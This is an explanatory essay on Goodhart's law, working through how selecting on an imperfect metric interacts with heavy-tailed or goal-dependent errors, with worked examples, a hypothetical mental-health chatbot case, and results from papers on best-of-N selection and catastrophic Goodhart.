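# Goodhart's law and rare catastrophic events: when optimising a metric does harm

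## Metrics, goals and the gap between them

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975 in a discussion of monetary policy, and writers on education, management and machine learning have since taken it up. In each of these fields, people have a goal that is hard or impossible to measure directly, so they optimise a metric, a measurable stand-in, instead. How much harm this does can depend on rare cases in which the metric is badly wrong.

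Consider a chatbot that offers mental-health support. Its operator has two versions and must release one of them. Users rate their conversations from 0 to 1, and version A averages 0.80 while version B averages 0.84. Leaving rare disasters aside, a conversation with A brings 1 unit of benefit and a conversation with B brings 1.05. Some users, however, arrive in crisis, with signs of suicidal intent, self-harm, psychosis or mania, and very occasionally the chatbot gives such a person a response that could contribute to grave harm. Version A fails in this serious way in 1 conversation per 100,000 and version B in 4 per 100,000. Count each serious failure as a loss of 50,000 units, a figure chosen purely for illustration. The average worth of a conversation is then

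- version A: 1 − 50,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.5
- version B: 1.05 − 50,000 × 4/100,000 = −0.95

An operator who relies on the ratings releases B, which does more harm than good. The operator could hardly have seen this in the ratings, because even if all of B's serious failures were rated zero, B's average would drop by about 0.00003, less than a thousandth of its lead over A. B is the worse version if a serious failure does more than about 1,700 units of harm, so the ranking doesn't depend on the figure of 50,000. The operator would have to count failures directly, and telling 1 in 100,000 from 4 in 100,000 takes a very large number of conversations.

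### Where the law comes from

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a first-person account reposted without a byline but evidently Goodhart's own, says that each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income in money terms. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had targeted. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Radix UK's *Big data* quotes the remark, which Goodhart did not intend as a theory. He told its author, in an interview for the book *Tickbox*, that it was "a throwaway line in a speech".

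The version that most people quote came later, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which discusses the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) points out in a note on the law that she was following Keith Hoskin, who had written on the history of accountability a year earlier. Both wordings cover cases where a measure becomes less informative while the goal still improves, as well as cases where the goal suffers badly.

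*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that go under the one name. In regressional Goodhart, selecting on an imperfect metric selects for its noise as well as for the goal. In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the usual relationship between metric and goal no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. In causal Goodhart, the person in charge intervenes in a way that breaks the link between metric and goal, as when a teacher changes pupils' marks without improving what they know. In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the metric for their own aims, as in the story (possibly a legend) that a reward for dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed the snakes.

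Goodhart's later work models this last kind. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) describe a statistician who fits a prediction formula to unmanipulated past data and then publishes it. Future applicants (for credit, say) can alter their recorded characteristics at some cost, and they gain most by altering whatever carries the most weight in the formula. In the simplest case, where the cost rises with the square of the alteration, every score rises by the sum of the squared weights divided by a cost parameter. With weights of 0.6 and 0.2 and a cost parameter of 1, the inflation is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. A statistician who knows the costs can subtract that amount in advance and keep the predictions as accurate as before, but applicants still waste effort on manipulation.

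In the chatbot example, nobody gamed the ratings, and the operator only chose the version with the higher score. Selection alone can cause the harm, and a simple equation shows how.

### The metric as goal plus discrepancy

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the metric M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ:

M = G + ξ, so that ξ = M − G.

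The candidates to choose between can be almost anything. El-Mhamdi and Hoang mention research papers, strategic plans and the weights of a neural network; for a chatbot, they might be replies or whole versions of the chatbot. The discrepancy ξ is large and positive when a bad candidate scores well. As long as the metric and the goal are on the same scale, the equation is true by definition, so the important questions are how often ξ takes large values and whether those values depend on G.

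We can put the two chatbot versions into this form by converting their ratings into units of benefit, at 1.25 units per rating point. The metric is then 1.00 for A and 1.05 for B, while the goal is 0.5 for A and −0.95 for B. The discrepancy, which equals the expected loss from serious failures, is therefore 0.5 for A and 2.0 for B. B scores 0.05 higher than A on the metric, but its discrepancy is 1.5 larger.

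Two dice show why a high metric tends to come with a high discrepancy. The first die is the goal, the second is the discrepancy, and their total is the metric. Over all 36 combinations, the second die averages 3.5. Among the combinations that total 10 or more, it averages 5.3, although nobody selected on the second die by itself, because a high total is easier to reach when both dice are high. The first die also averages 5.3 among these combinations, so selection has improved the goal, but by less than the metric rose.

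Now repaint the second die so that its faces read 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 30. The six highest totals all contain the 30, and among them the first die averages 3.5, no better than in a random throw. Gentler selection would have done more good, since among the 16 highest totals the first die averages 4.4. (The single highest total, 36, does have a 6 on the first die, because no face above 30 exists to compete with it. The heavy tails defined below have no such last face.)

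Checking that the metric correlates well with the goal is not enough to guard against this, because a correlation over all the candidates mostly reflects the ordinary ones. Suppose that a rater scores 999 of 1,000 replies exactly right, with true values spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, and gives the remaining reply a 1 when it is worth 0. The correlation between score and true value is about 0.99, even though the reply with the highest score is worth nothing.

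El-Mhamdi and Hoang make the point more generally. When the discrepancy is independent of the goal, the overall correlation is

ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² = Var(ξ)/Var(G).

This formula depends only on the two variances, not on the shape of the extremes. If the correlation is 0.99 and both goal and discrepancy follow normal distributions (bell curves), the metric remains a useful guide among the top scorers until selection is as strict as roughly 2 candidates in 100 billion, by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximation. If the discrepancy has a much thicker tail, they suggest keeping at least the top 14%. At a correlation of 0.9, the same rule allows discarding little more than the lower half, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These cut-offs are a rule of thumb, because the real turning point varies with the distributions. But the gap between 14% and 2 in 100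 billion is so wide that an evaluator who knows the correlation and nothing about the tail can infer very little about the candidates that selection will pick.

### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part that contains its extreme values. Tails differ in how quickly the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks as x grows. In a light tail, the chance shrinks at least as fast as an exponential, where each fixed increase in x divides the chance by the same factor. In a heavy tail, it shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A power law is a heavy tail in which the chance is proportional to x raised to a fixed negative power, so each doubling of x divides the chance by the same factor.

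| Tail | Example | Chance of exceeding 10 | Chance of exceeding 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | about 10⁻²¹⁷⁴ |
| Exponential | Chance of exceeding x is e^(−x) | 1 in 22,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Heavy, but not a power law | Chance of exceeding x is e^(−√x) | 1 in 24 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Power law | Chance of exceeding x is 1/x², for x above 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

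Values above 100 will in practice never occur under the first two distributions, but they will appear in any large enough set of candidates under the last two. Of these two heavy-tailed distributions, e^(−√x) produces more values above 10, while the power law produces more above 100. Someone who had seen only moderate errors could therefore easily misjudge which distribution produces the worst ones.

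Tails also differ in how large a discrepancy is likely to be once it is already extreme. Discrepancies above 100 average 101 under the exponential example and 200 under the power law. With a heavy tail, an even larger discrepancy is never much harder to find than the last one, and strict selection on the metric will tend to find it.

The discrepancy M − G can be very large even when the rating M cannot exceed 1, because the goal G has no comparable floor. A conversation that receives a rating of 0.84 and contributes to a death has a very large discrepancy, due entirely to the low value of G. Strictly speaking, a loss fixed at 50,000 units does not produce a heavy tail, since no larger loss is possible. But real harms vary in size, and their distribution may look heavy-tailed over the whole range that concerns an evaluator. In such cases the discrepancy also depends on the goal and is large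 precisely when G is low.

### The baseline and the four outcomes

To tell whether optimisation helped, we can compare its result with a baseline, which is the expected value of the goal when someone picks a candidate without using the metric. For the two chatbot versions, a coin toss gives an average of (0.5 − 0.95)/2, or about −0.23, while choosing by rating gives −0.95. This baseline only covers the choice among candidates, so an operator should also ask whether to offer any of them. If 0 stands for having no chatbot, the coin toss is also worse than offering none.

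Optimisation can disappoint in four ways, which are easiest to tell apart with numbers. Suppose the baseline is 0 and moderate selection on the metric raises the expected value of the goal to 2.

- **Weak Goodhart effect:** beyond some point, further selection no longer helps, and the goal stays at 2.
- **Strong Goodhart effect:** further selection lowers the goal from its peak, say to 1.
- **Catastrophic Goodhart:** extreme selection returns the goal to the baseline of 0, as nearly happened with the repainted die.
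- **Below-baseline harm:** the goal falls under 0, and a random choice would have served it better.

The word "catastrophic" is a little misleading, because it means only that everything gained by optimisation is lost. A disaster in the ordinary sense would be an outcome worse than the baseline. Selecting high scores cannot cause such an outcome when the discrepancy between the metric and the goal is independent of the goal, but it can when the discrepancy and the goal are linked, as in the chatbot example.

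The terms "strong" and "weak" have no settled meanings in the technical literature on Goodhart's law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect weak if the correlation between metric and goal among the top scorers is near zero, and strong if it is negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define the terms by where the goal ends up. The effect is weak if the goal's expected value stays short of its maximum, and strong if optimisation drives the goal to its minimum, which is a form of below-baseline harm. They add a "benign" case, in which the correlation fades to zero while the goal keeps rising to its maximum.

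The same situation can therefore have different labels, even in two papers that share an author. When the goal is light-tailed and the discrepancy is independent of it and follows a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the result strong, while Majka and El-Mhamdi call it weak. When the goal and discrepancy are independent and both normal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the result a "very weak" Goodhart's law, while Majka and El-Mhamdi call it benign. By the definitions in the list above, this second case shows no Goodhart effect, because the expected goal never stops rising.

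## How the tail of the discrepancy decides what optimisation achieves

The simplest case to analyse is one in which the discrepancy is independent of the goal, so knowing how good a candidate is doesn't help us predict the error in its score. Any trouble must then come from the shapes of the two distributions, which lets us see the effect a heavy tail can have by itself. Real metrics rarely have this independence, and the chatbot ratings did not.

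### A worked example

Suppose that half of all candidates are good (G = 1) and half are bad (G = 0). We see only the metric M = G + ξ, and we keep every candidate with M ≥ t. A good candidate passes if ξ ≥ t − 1, whereas a bad one needs ξ ≥ t. Good and bad candidates are equally common, so the odds that a kept candidate is good are

P(ξ ≥ t − 1) / P(ξ ≥ t).

To be kept, a bad candidate needs one more unit of discrepancy than a good one, so the share of good candidates among those we keep depends on how much rarer the larger discrepancy is. The table gives this share for a standard normal discrepancy, an exponential one with rate 1, and a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is x^(−2.5) for x ≥ 1.

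| Threshold t | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 11 | above 0.999 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

With the normal discrepancy, 2.3% of good candidates and 0.13% of bad ones pass at t = 3, so the odds are about 17 to 1. At t = 5 far fewer candidates pass, but the odds rise to 110 to 1. Stricter selection always helps here because a normal tail falls faster the further out it goes, so the extra unit of discrepancy a bad candidate needs becomes ever less likely.

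An exponential tail falls by the same factor, e ≈ 2.72, over every unit. The odds that a remaining candidate is good are therefore 2.72 to 1 at any threshold of 1 or more, and the share of good candidates stays at 2.72/3.72 = 0.73. Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 is an example of a weak Goodhart effect, because it discards about 86% of the remaining good candidates and the same percentage of the bad ones.

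With the power law the odds are (t/(t − 1))^2.5, which shrink towards 1 as t grows. At t = 2 every good candidate still passes, because no discrepancy is smaller than 1, but only 18% of the bad ones do, so the share of good candidates peaks at 1/1.18 = 0.85. At t = 11 a good candidate needs a discrepancy of 10 and a bad one needs 11, which makes little difference so far out in the tail, and the odds fall to 1.27. At t = 101 the share is 0.506. Selection past t = 2 produces a strong Goodhart effect, which becomes catastrophic in the limit because the share returns to the baseline of 0.5.

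The overall correlation is about 0.45 in both the normal and exponential columns, because both discrepancies have a variance of 1. It therefore can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

### Goals with an upper limit

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for a goal that takes values evenly between 0 and 1. If the discrepancy is exponential with rate λ, the average goal among the kept candidates stops changing once the threshold reaches 1. From there on it equals

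e^λ/(e^λ − 1) − 1/λ.

This is 0.58 when the mean discrepancy, 1/λ, is 1, and 0.90 when the mean discrepancy is 0.1. In the second case, the plateau begins once we keep no more than the top 10% of candidates. On the plateau, the correlation between metric and goal among the kept candidates is exactly zero, because they exceed the threshold by 1/λ on average, whatever their goal value.

With a power-law discrepancy, the average goal rises, then falls, and finally returns to its starting value of 0.5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use β for the exponent of the power law's density. This is one more than the exponent for the chance of exceeding x, so β = 3.5 in the worked example. They show that the correlation between score and goal among the kept candidates eventually turns negative, so those with higher scores tend to be worse.

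The reason is that power-law discrepancies overshoot in proportion to their size. Given that a discrepancy is at least x, its average is x + x/(β − 2). A candidate with goal g passes the threshold m only if its discrepancy is at least m − g, and so its average score, if it passes, is

E[M | M ≥ m, G = g] = m + (m − g)/(β − 2).

The formula holds once the threshold is high enough that even the best candidate needs more than the smallest possible discrepancy. The right-hand side falls as g rises. In the worked example with m = 3, the bad candidates that pass score 3 + 3/1.5 = 5.0 on average, and the good ones score 3 + 2/1.5 = 4.3. Bad candidates need a larger discrepancy to pass, and under a power law, the larger the discrepancy needed, the larger the average overshoot. With a normal discrepancy and the same threshold, good candidates overshoot by more, 0.37 on average compared with 0.28 for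 bad ones.

As the threshold rises, the negative correlation shrinks back to zero, because the gap between the average scores of bad and good candidates stays fixed at 1/(β − 2), or 0.67 in the example, while the spread of the scores grows in proportion to m. In the example, the correlation is −0.13 at t = 2, its lowest point, and −0.02 at t = 11. The share of good candidates falls from 0.85 to 0.56 between the same two thresholds, even though both correlations are small enough to be mistaken for noise.

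The correlation among the selected candidates can be much more negative when the metric tracks the goal closely overall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a power-law discrepancy that shrinks towards zero, so that the overall correlation between metric and goal approaches 1, while selection becomes stricter at the same rate. The correlation among the selected candidates tends to −0.41 for β = 3.5 and to −0.5 for β near 4. With a better metric, the reversal still occurs, but at a stricter level of selection.

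### How strict is too strict

This last result is the source of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb on selectivity. They find that the trouble starts when the fraction of candidates we keep is about as small as ε, the ratio of the standard deviation of the discrepancy to that of the goal. They therefore suggest keeping at least the fraction

ε = √(1/ρ² − 1),

where ρ is the overall correlation. This is how they arrive at the earlier figure of 14% for ρ = 0.99. For ρ = 0.9 the formula gives 48% (they print 49%).

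The rule assumes that the discrepancy is independent of the goal and follows a power law, that the goal is bounded, and that ε is small. It also leaves out constant factors. The constants in the theorems are unreliable because El-Mhamdi and Hoang are inconsistent about the variance of the evenly spread goal, which is 1/12. This does not affect the signs or rates.

We can check the rule by computing the average goal exactly for an evenly spread goal and β = 3.5. At a correlation of 0.9, the average goal peaks when we keep the top 10%, and at 0.99 when we keep the top 3.5%. The rule therefore stops four or five times too early in this setting. At a correlation of 0.99 the caution costs little compared with the cost of going too far:

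| Share of candidates kept | Average goal |
|---|---|
| 14% (the rule of thumb) | 0.92 |
| 3.5% (the true peak) | 0.97 |
| 0.1% | 0.83 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.57 |

The rule is less useful for weaker metrics. In the worked power-law example, ε is about 3, so the rule would exclude any selection, even though keeping the top 59% of candidates raises the share of good ones from 0.5 to 0.85.

### Goals without an upper limit

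When the goal is bounded, only the discrepancy can push the score higher beyond a certain point. If the goal can also take extreme values, the outcome depends on how its tail compares with the discrepancy's.

Two normal distributions are the case, mentioned earlier, in which the goal keeps rising while the correlation among the selected candidates fades to zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that it fades extremely slowly. With an overall correlation of 0.9, the correlation is 0.54 within the top 1% and 0.36 within the top one in a million. Over the same range the average goal rises from 2.4 to 4.5 standard deviations above its mean. The correlation falls because strict selection leaves scores that barely differ from one another, so that the remaining differences in the goal have little to do with the score. Majka and El-Mhamdi give the growth of the average goal at high thresholds. For independent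 normal variables with mean 0, it approaches the threshold multiplied by

Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)),

which is 0.81 times the threshold at a correlation of 0.9. The goal gets a constant share of every further increase in the score.

When the goal and the discrepancy both follow power laws, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the result depends on which has the heavier tail. If the goal does, nearly every extreme score belongs to an extremely good candidate, and the correlation among the selected candidates approaches 1. If the discrepancy does, nearly every extreme score is an extreme error. They conclude that the correlation then turns negative and further optimisation harms the goal.

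That conclusion holds only if the two exponents differ by more than 1, because the constant in the formula otherwise has the wrong sign. With a smaller difference, the correlation is positive and the average goal keeps rising. Suppose that the chance of exceeding x is x^(−2.5) for the discrepancy and x^(−3) for the goal, both starting at x = 1. Among candidates that score above 10,000, only about 1% score that high because of a large goal value. But the goal averages about 15,000 in that 1%, so it averages about 150 across all the selected candidates, compared with 1.5 without selection. If the goal's tail is x^(−4) instead, only about one selected candidate in a million scores that high because of its goal value, and the average stays close to 1.33, its value without selection.

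In the first of these cases, the average is 150, but a process that picks one candidate at random from those above the threshold gets an extreme error 99 times in 100. How much that average matters depends on how many candidates the process can try.

An unbounded goal can also delay the reversal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot a case where the discrepancy's exponent β is 3.5, the goal's is 7, and ε is 1/256. The average goal starts to fall only when selection reaches about 1 in 4 million. For a bounded goal with the same ε, selection would become dangerous near 1 in 256 by the rule of thumb.

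### Two theorems on selection above a threshold

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two results that do not assume a particular family of distributions. They mainly study training language models with a penalty on how far the model drifts from its starting point, but they also cover plain selection above a threshold.

Their theorem on heavy tails has three conditions besides independence. The goal has a finite mean. The discrepancy is subexponential, meaning that for large x the sum of two independent draws is twice as likely to exceed x as a single draw. (This is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and power laws and log-normal distributions both satisfy it.) Finally, the goal's tail is lighter than that of the discrepancy by more than a factor of t:

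t^p · P(G > t) / P(ξ > t) → 0 for some p > 1.

Under these conditions, E[G | M ≥ t] returns to the baseline E[G] as t grows. For two power laws, the last condition means that the exponents differ by more than 1, the same boundary as in the calculation above.

The proof divides the candidates above the threshold according to the value of G and shows that no group can hold the average away from the baseline:

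- **Very low G.** These candidates are rare to begin with, and they would need an even larger discrepancy to pass.
- **Moderate G.** Nearly all selected candidates fall here. The tail of the discrepancy is so flat at this distance that it admits them almost regardless of G. With the power law from the worked example, a bad candidate is only 0.25% less likely than a good one to pass a threshold of 1,000.
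- **Large G, but well short of the threshold.** Such a candidate needs both a large goal and a large discrepancy, and one huge value is much more likely than two large ones.
- **G near or above the threshold.** The goal's tail is too light for these candidates to matter.

The third point is a basic difference between heavy and light tails. Suppose two independent quantities both follow the power law with exponent 2.5. A single value above 1,000 is about a million times more likely than two values both above 500. The opposite holds for two standard normal quantities, where two values above 4 are over a million times more likely than a single value above 8. Both components, including the goal, therefore tend to contribute to an extreme total when the tails are light, while one component usually supplies nearly all of it when they are heavy.

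The second theorem covers discrepancies that die out faster than any exponential, in the sense that

P(ξ > t + 1) / P(ξ > t) → 0.

If the goal has a finite mean and no upper limit, its expected value then grows without bound as the threshold rises, whatever the shape of its own tail. A normally distributed discrepancy meets the condition.

Neither theorem applies to an exponential discrepancy, because the ratio in the last formula stays constant. The outcome depends on the goal. For instance, with a standard normal goal and an exponential discrepancy of rate 1, the average goal rises from 0 and levels off at 1.

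### A classification by the rate at which errors become rarer

For bounded goals, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a single criterion that includes the exponential case. They study best-of-N selection, in which a system generates N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. If p is the density of the discrepancy, let

ψ(x) = −(d/dx) ln p(x),

the rate at which the logarithm of the density falls at x. It measures how much less plausible an error becomes when it has to be slightly larger. The outcome of extreme selection depends on λ, the limit of ψ(x) as x grows.

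| Discrepancy | λ | Average goal at extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | infinite | the highest possible value |
| Laplace (a two-sided exponential) | positive and finite | a plateau between the baseline and the highest value |
| Student's t, Pareto (a power law), log-normal | 0 | the baseline |

At the limit, extreme scores reweight the candidates by a factor e^(λG), so the average goal becomes

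E[G e^(λG)] / E[e^(λG)].

When λ = 0, every candidate has the same weight and the metric has no effect. As λ grows, weight shifts towards the candidates that score best on the metric.

In the worked example, when good and bad candidates are equally common, the logarithm of the odds that a candidate with score s is good equals the integral of ψ from s − 1 to s. For the exponential discrepancy, ψ is 1, so the odds are e and the share of good candidates is 0.73, as before. For the normal discrepancy, the integral is s − 1/2, which grows without limit as s increases. For the power law, it is 3.5 × ln(s/(s − 1)), which shrinks to zero.

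If the average goal exceeds the baseline at some finite N but eventually returns to it, some finite N must be best. Gui and colleagues looked for this best N in simulations with an evenly spread goal, six levels of correlation and values of N up to 512, using 20,000 sets of candidates for each setting. With normal errors, the average goal never fell. With Laplace errors, they found plateaus but no supported decline. Student's t distribution has a power-law tail whose exponent is its number of degrees of freedom. With t-distributed errors and 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, the average goal rose and then fell at all six correlations. The fall was later and smaller when the correlation was higher.

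With 30 degrees of freedom, however, the goal was still rising at N = 512, although in theory this distribution belongs to the same class as the others. The excess over the baseline shrinks roughly as N^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. At N = 512 this factor is about 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30. With ν = 30, a system that never generates more than a few hundred candidates would not reach the decline, and its operator could treat the discrepancy as light-tailed.

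Log-normal errors are an even clearer case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated one such discrepancy with an evenly spread goal, and the average goal seemed to rise, fall and rise again. They could not prove this and had doubts about the computation's accuracy. By the classification above, the average must eventually return to 0.5, so a second rise could only be temporary. But the average can stay well above 0.5 even at thresholds that almost no candidate passes. For a log-normal discrepancy whose logarithm has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.24, close to the one they simulated, the average goal is 0.85 above a threshold of 3, which about 3 candidates in 10,000 pass. It is still 0.57 at a threshold of 100, which fewer than one candidate in 10^80 passes.

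The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a light-tailed discrepancy can also do damage within the range that selection reaches. For example, a metric might usually be accurate, with 99% of discrepancies drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 and the other 1% from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5. This mixture is light-tailed because both of its parts are. If good and bad candidates are again equal in number, the share of good candidates changes as follows.

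| Threshold t | Share of candidates kept | Share of good candidates among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 49% | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.56 |
| 20 | about 1 in 2 million | 0.70 |

At t = 3, almost every candidate that passes comes from the inaccurate 1%, where one unit of goal makes little difference to whether a candidate passes. The share recovers at higher thresholds, as the theory for light tails requires, but few real selection processes come close to being that strict. A metric that is nearly always right and occasionally very wrong can therefore lose most of its value under selection, even without a heavy tail in the technical sense.

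Gui and colleagues also prove a condition that excludes such a dip. If the logarithm of the discrepancy's density is concave, meaning that its graph never bends upwards, then for every bounded goal and at every level of selection, a higher score never means a lower expected goal, and a larger N never lowers it. Normal, Laplace and exponential discrepancies all satisfy the condition, but the mixture does not. If a discrepancy has a positive, reasonably smooth density that fails the condition, there is some two-valued goal for which a higher score means a lower expected goal over some range. An evaluator who wants assurance over a realistic range therefore needs to know the shape of the whole distribution of errors, including any small group of candidates on which the metric is much less accurate.

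### Why the goal does not fall below the baseline

All the outcomes in this section, including the worst ones, leave the goal at or above its baseline. The technical post *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, which contains an earlier version of Kwa and colleagues' proofs, gives a short argument for why this must be so. Fix the discrepancy at some value c. A candidate then passes the threshold t exactly when G ≥ t − c, and removing the candidates with the lowest goals cannot reduce the average. This is true for every c, so it remains true when we average over all the values that the discrepancy takes among the candidates that pass. Hence

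E[G | M ≥ t] ≥ E[G]

for every threshold and every pair of distributions with a finite mean for the goal, however heavy the tails.

A similar argument applies to best-of-N. If we hold the discrepancies and the other candidates fixed, raising a candidate's goal value never makes it less likely to win. Selection therefore favours candidates with higher goal values or, at worst, is independent of the goal value. A heavy tail wastes the effort of generating and scoring the candidates, and loses the improvement that milder selection would have kept.

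The same reasoning applies to rare disasters as well as averages. A candidate is disastrous if its goal is below some fixed level. Among candidates with the same discrepancy, discarding those with the lowest goals cannot increase the proportion of disastrous ones in the rest. A candidate selected on the metric is therefore no more likely to be disastrous than one picked at random.

One step of the argument relies on independence, because fixing the discrepancy must leave the distribution of the goal unchanged. If large discrepancies occur mostly where the goal is low, fixing a large c selects mostly bad candidates, and the comparison with the baseline fails. So if selecting on a metric raises the rate of serious failures by more than chance can explain, an evaluator can conclude that the discrepancy depends on the goal.

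## When optimisation leaves things worse than no optimisation

Selecting on the metric can push the goal below its baseline only if large discrepancies tend to occur when the goal is low. This can happen even if the discrepancy isn't heavy-tailed. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), a blog post from the work that led to Kwa and colleagues' paper, includes an exercise in constructing a metric that is right on average for every value of the goal but still selects candidates worse than random ones.

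### Two bell curves of different widths

Suppose again that half of all candidates are good (G = 1) and half are bad (G = 0). The discrepancy is normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 for good candidates and 2 for bad ones. The metric is therefore unbiased for both groups but less precise for bad candidates.

A good candidate passes the threshold t if its discrepancy is at least t − 1, which is t − 1 standard deviations. A bad candidate needs a discrepancy of at least t, but this is only t/2 standard deviations for a bad candidate.

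| Threshold t | Standard deviations a good candidate needs | Standard deviations a bad candidate needs | Share of candidates kept | Share of good candidates among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 57% | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 40% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 16% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.5% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.3% | 0.005 |

The share of good candidates among those selected peaks near t = 0.4. At t = 2, both good and bad candidates must score one standard deviation above their own group's mean to pass, so they pass equally often and selection does no better than picking at random. Above t = 2, bad candidates pass more often than good ones. At t = 5, only about 1 in 200 selected candidates is good, compared with half of random picks.

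Every distribution in this example is light-tailed, including the distribution of the discrepancy across all candidates. But the size of the discrepancy now carries information about the goal. Among candidates with a discrepancy of about 4, only about 1 in 200 is good, even before we set a threshold.

If we swapped the two standard deviations, the overall correlation between metric and goal would still be 0.30. But the good candidates would then have the larger errors, and the share of good ones at t = 3 would be 0.99 instead of 0.25. Dependence between error and goal can therefore help as well as harm, and we can't tell which from the correlation.

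### What an extreme score selects

Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result for bounded goals. They assume the error is normally distributed with mean 0 and a standard deviation σ(g) that varies continuously with the goal value g. If σ is largest at a single goal value, the average goal value at extreme scores tends to that value, and so does the result of best-of-N as N grows. If that value is below the average of all candidates, best-of-N eventually does worse than a random choice.

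The reason is visible in the logarithm of the density of a score s for a candidate with goal g:

−(s − g)² / (2σ(g)²) − ln σ(g).

For large s, the effect of differences in σ between candidates grows like s², while the effect of differences in g grows only like s. A high enough score will therefore favour the candidates with the widest errors, however much better the good candidates are.

In one simple case, the metric's error is proportional to the size of the goal, whether positive or negative. If the worst possible outcome is further from zero than the best possible one, selecting for extreme scores then picks the worst. This could happen in a support service where the worst conversations do far more harm than the best ones do good, and raters' errors are proportional to the harm or good done.

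Gui and colleagues checked the prediction in simulations like those described earlier. When the errors were wider for better candidates, the average goal was highest at the largest N, 512, in all six settings. When the errors were wider for worse candidates, the average goal peaked and then clearly fell in four of the six. The largest fall was 1.94 standard deviations of the goal, which left the result worse than random selection. In one of those four settings, the metric still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

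Making a metric more accurate can even cause the problem. Kwa and colleagues consider a goal that follows a standard normal distribution and a metric whose error has a standard deviation of 2 when the goal lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. If the same error applied to every candidate, the average goal would rise without limit as selection became stricter. With errors confined to the middle, the average returns to the baseline of 0, because exceptional candidates must reach the threshold on merit alone, while errors can still push mediocre ones over it. If we move the inaccurate band to goals between −2 and −1, the average tends to −1. The metric then selects candidates well below the baseline, even though it is right on average for every value of the goal and has only light-tailed errors.

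Some kinds of dependence are much easier to detect. Majka and El-Mhamdi study a goal and a discrepancy that are jointly normal with covariance c. At high thresholds, the average goal approaches the threshold multiplied by

(Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2c).

The numerator is the covariance between metric and goal, so the goal keeps rising as long as the overall correlation between the two is positive. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal has the larger variance, which guarantees a positive correlation. Without that assumption the goal can fall. If Var(G) = 1, Var(ξ) = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, the factor is −0.25. But the overall correlation is then −0.35, and anyone who measured it would know not to maximise the metric. The problem shows up in the correlation because the goal shifts the average discrepancy, whereas in the two-bell-curve example it changes only the spread.

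### The turning point in best-of-N

In best-of-N selection, the practical question is how large the number of candidates, n, can be before the wide errors of the bad candidates take over. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the selection as a contest between the highest score among the correct responses and the highest score among the wrong ones. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly

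μ + σ√(2 ln n).

If correct responses have the higher mean and wrong ones the larger spread, the correct side leads at first, but the wrong side gains on it as n grows. Setting the two expressions equal gives the turnover point:

n* = exp( (μ_correct − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_correct)²) ).

Suppose correct responses have an average score of 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones have an average score of 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Then n* = e^4.5, or about 90. An exact calculation, with equal numbers of correct and wrong responses, gives the results below.

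| Candidates generated (n) | Chance that the selected response is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.87 |
| 90 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 |

The best n is about 10, and selection becomes worse than random at roughly 1,100. Yano and colleagues report that n* agreed well with the best n in their own synthetic tests, but they describe it as the scale at which wrong responses catch up, not as the exact optimum. An operator who used n* as a limit in this case would generate about nine times as many candidates as is best. The formula is most useful for showing how strongly n* depends on the difference in spread. If the standard deviation for wrong responses were 1.5 instead of 2, n* would be e^18, or about 66 million.

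The metric in this example ranks the correct response above the wrong one in 91% of pairs that contain one of each. Yano and colleagues point out that this pairwise accuracy determines whether choosing between two candidates is better than taking just one. At large n, the result depends on the upper tails of the score distributions, so a metric can do well on pairs and still fail at n = 1,000.

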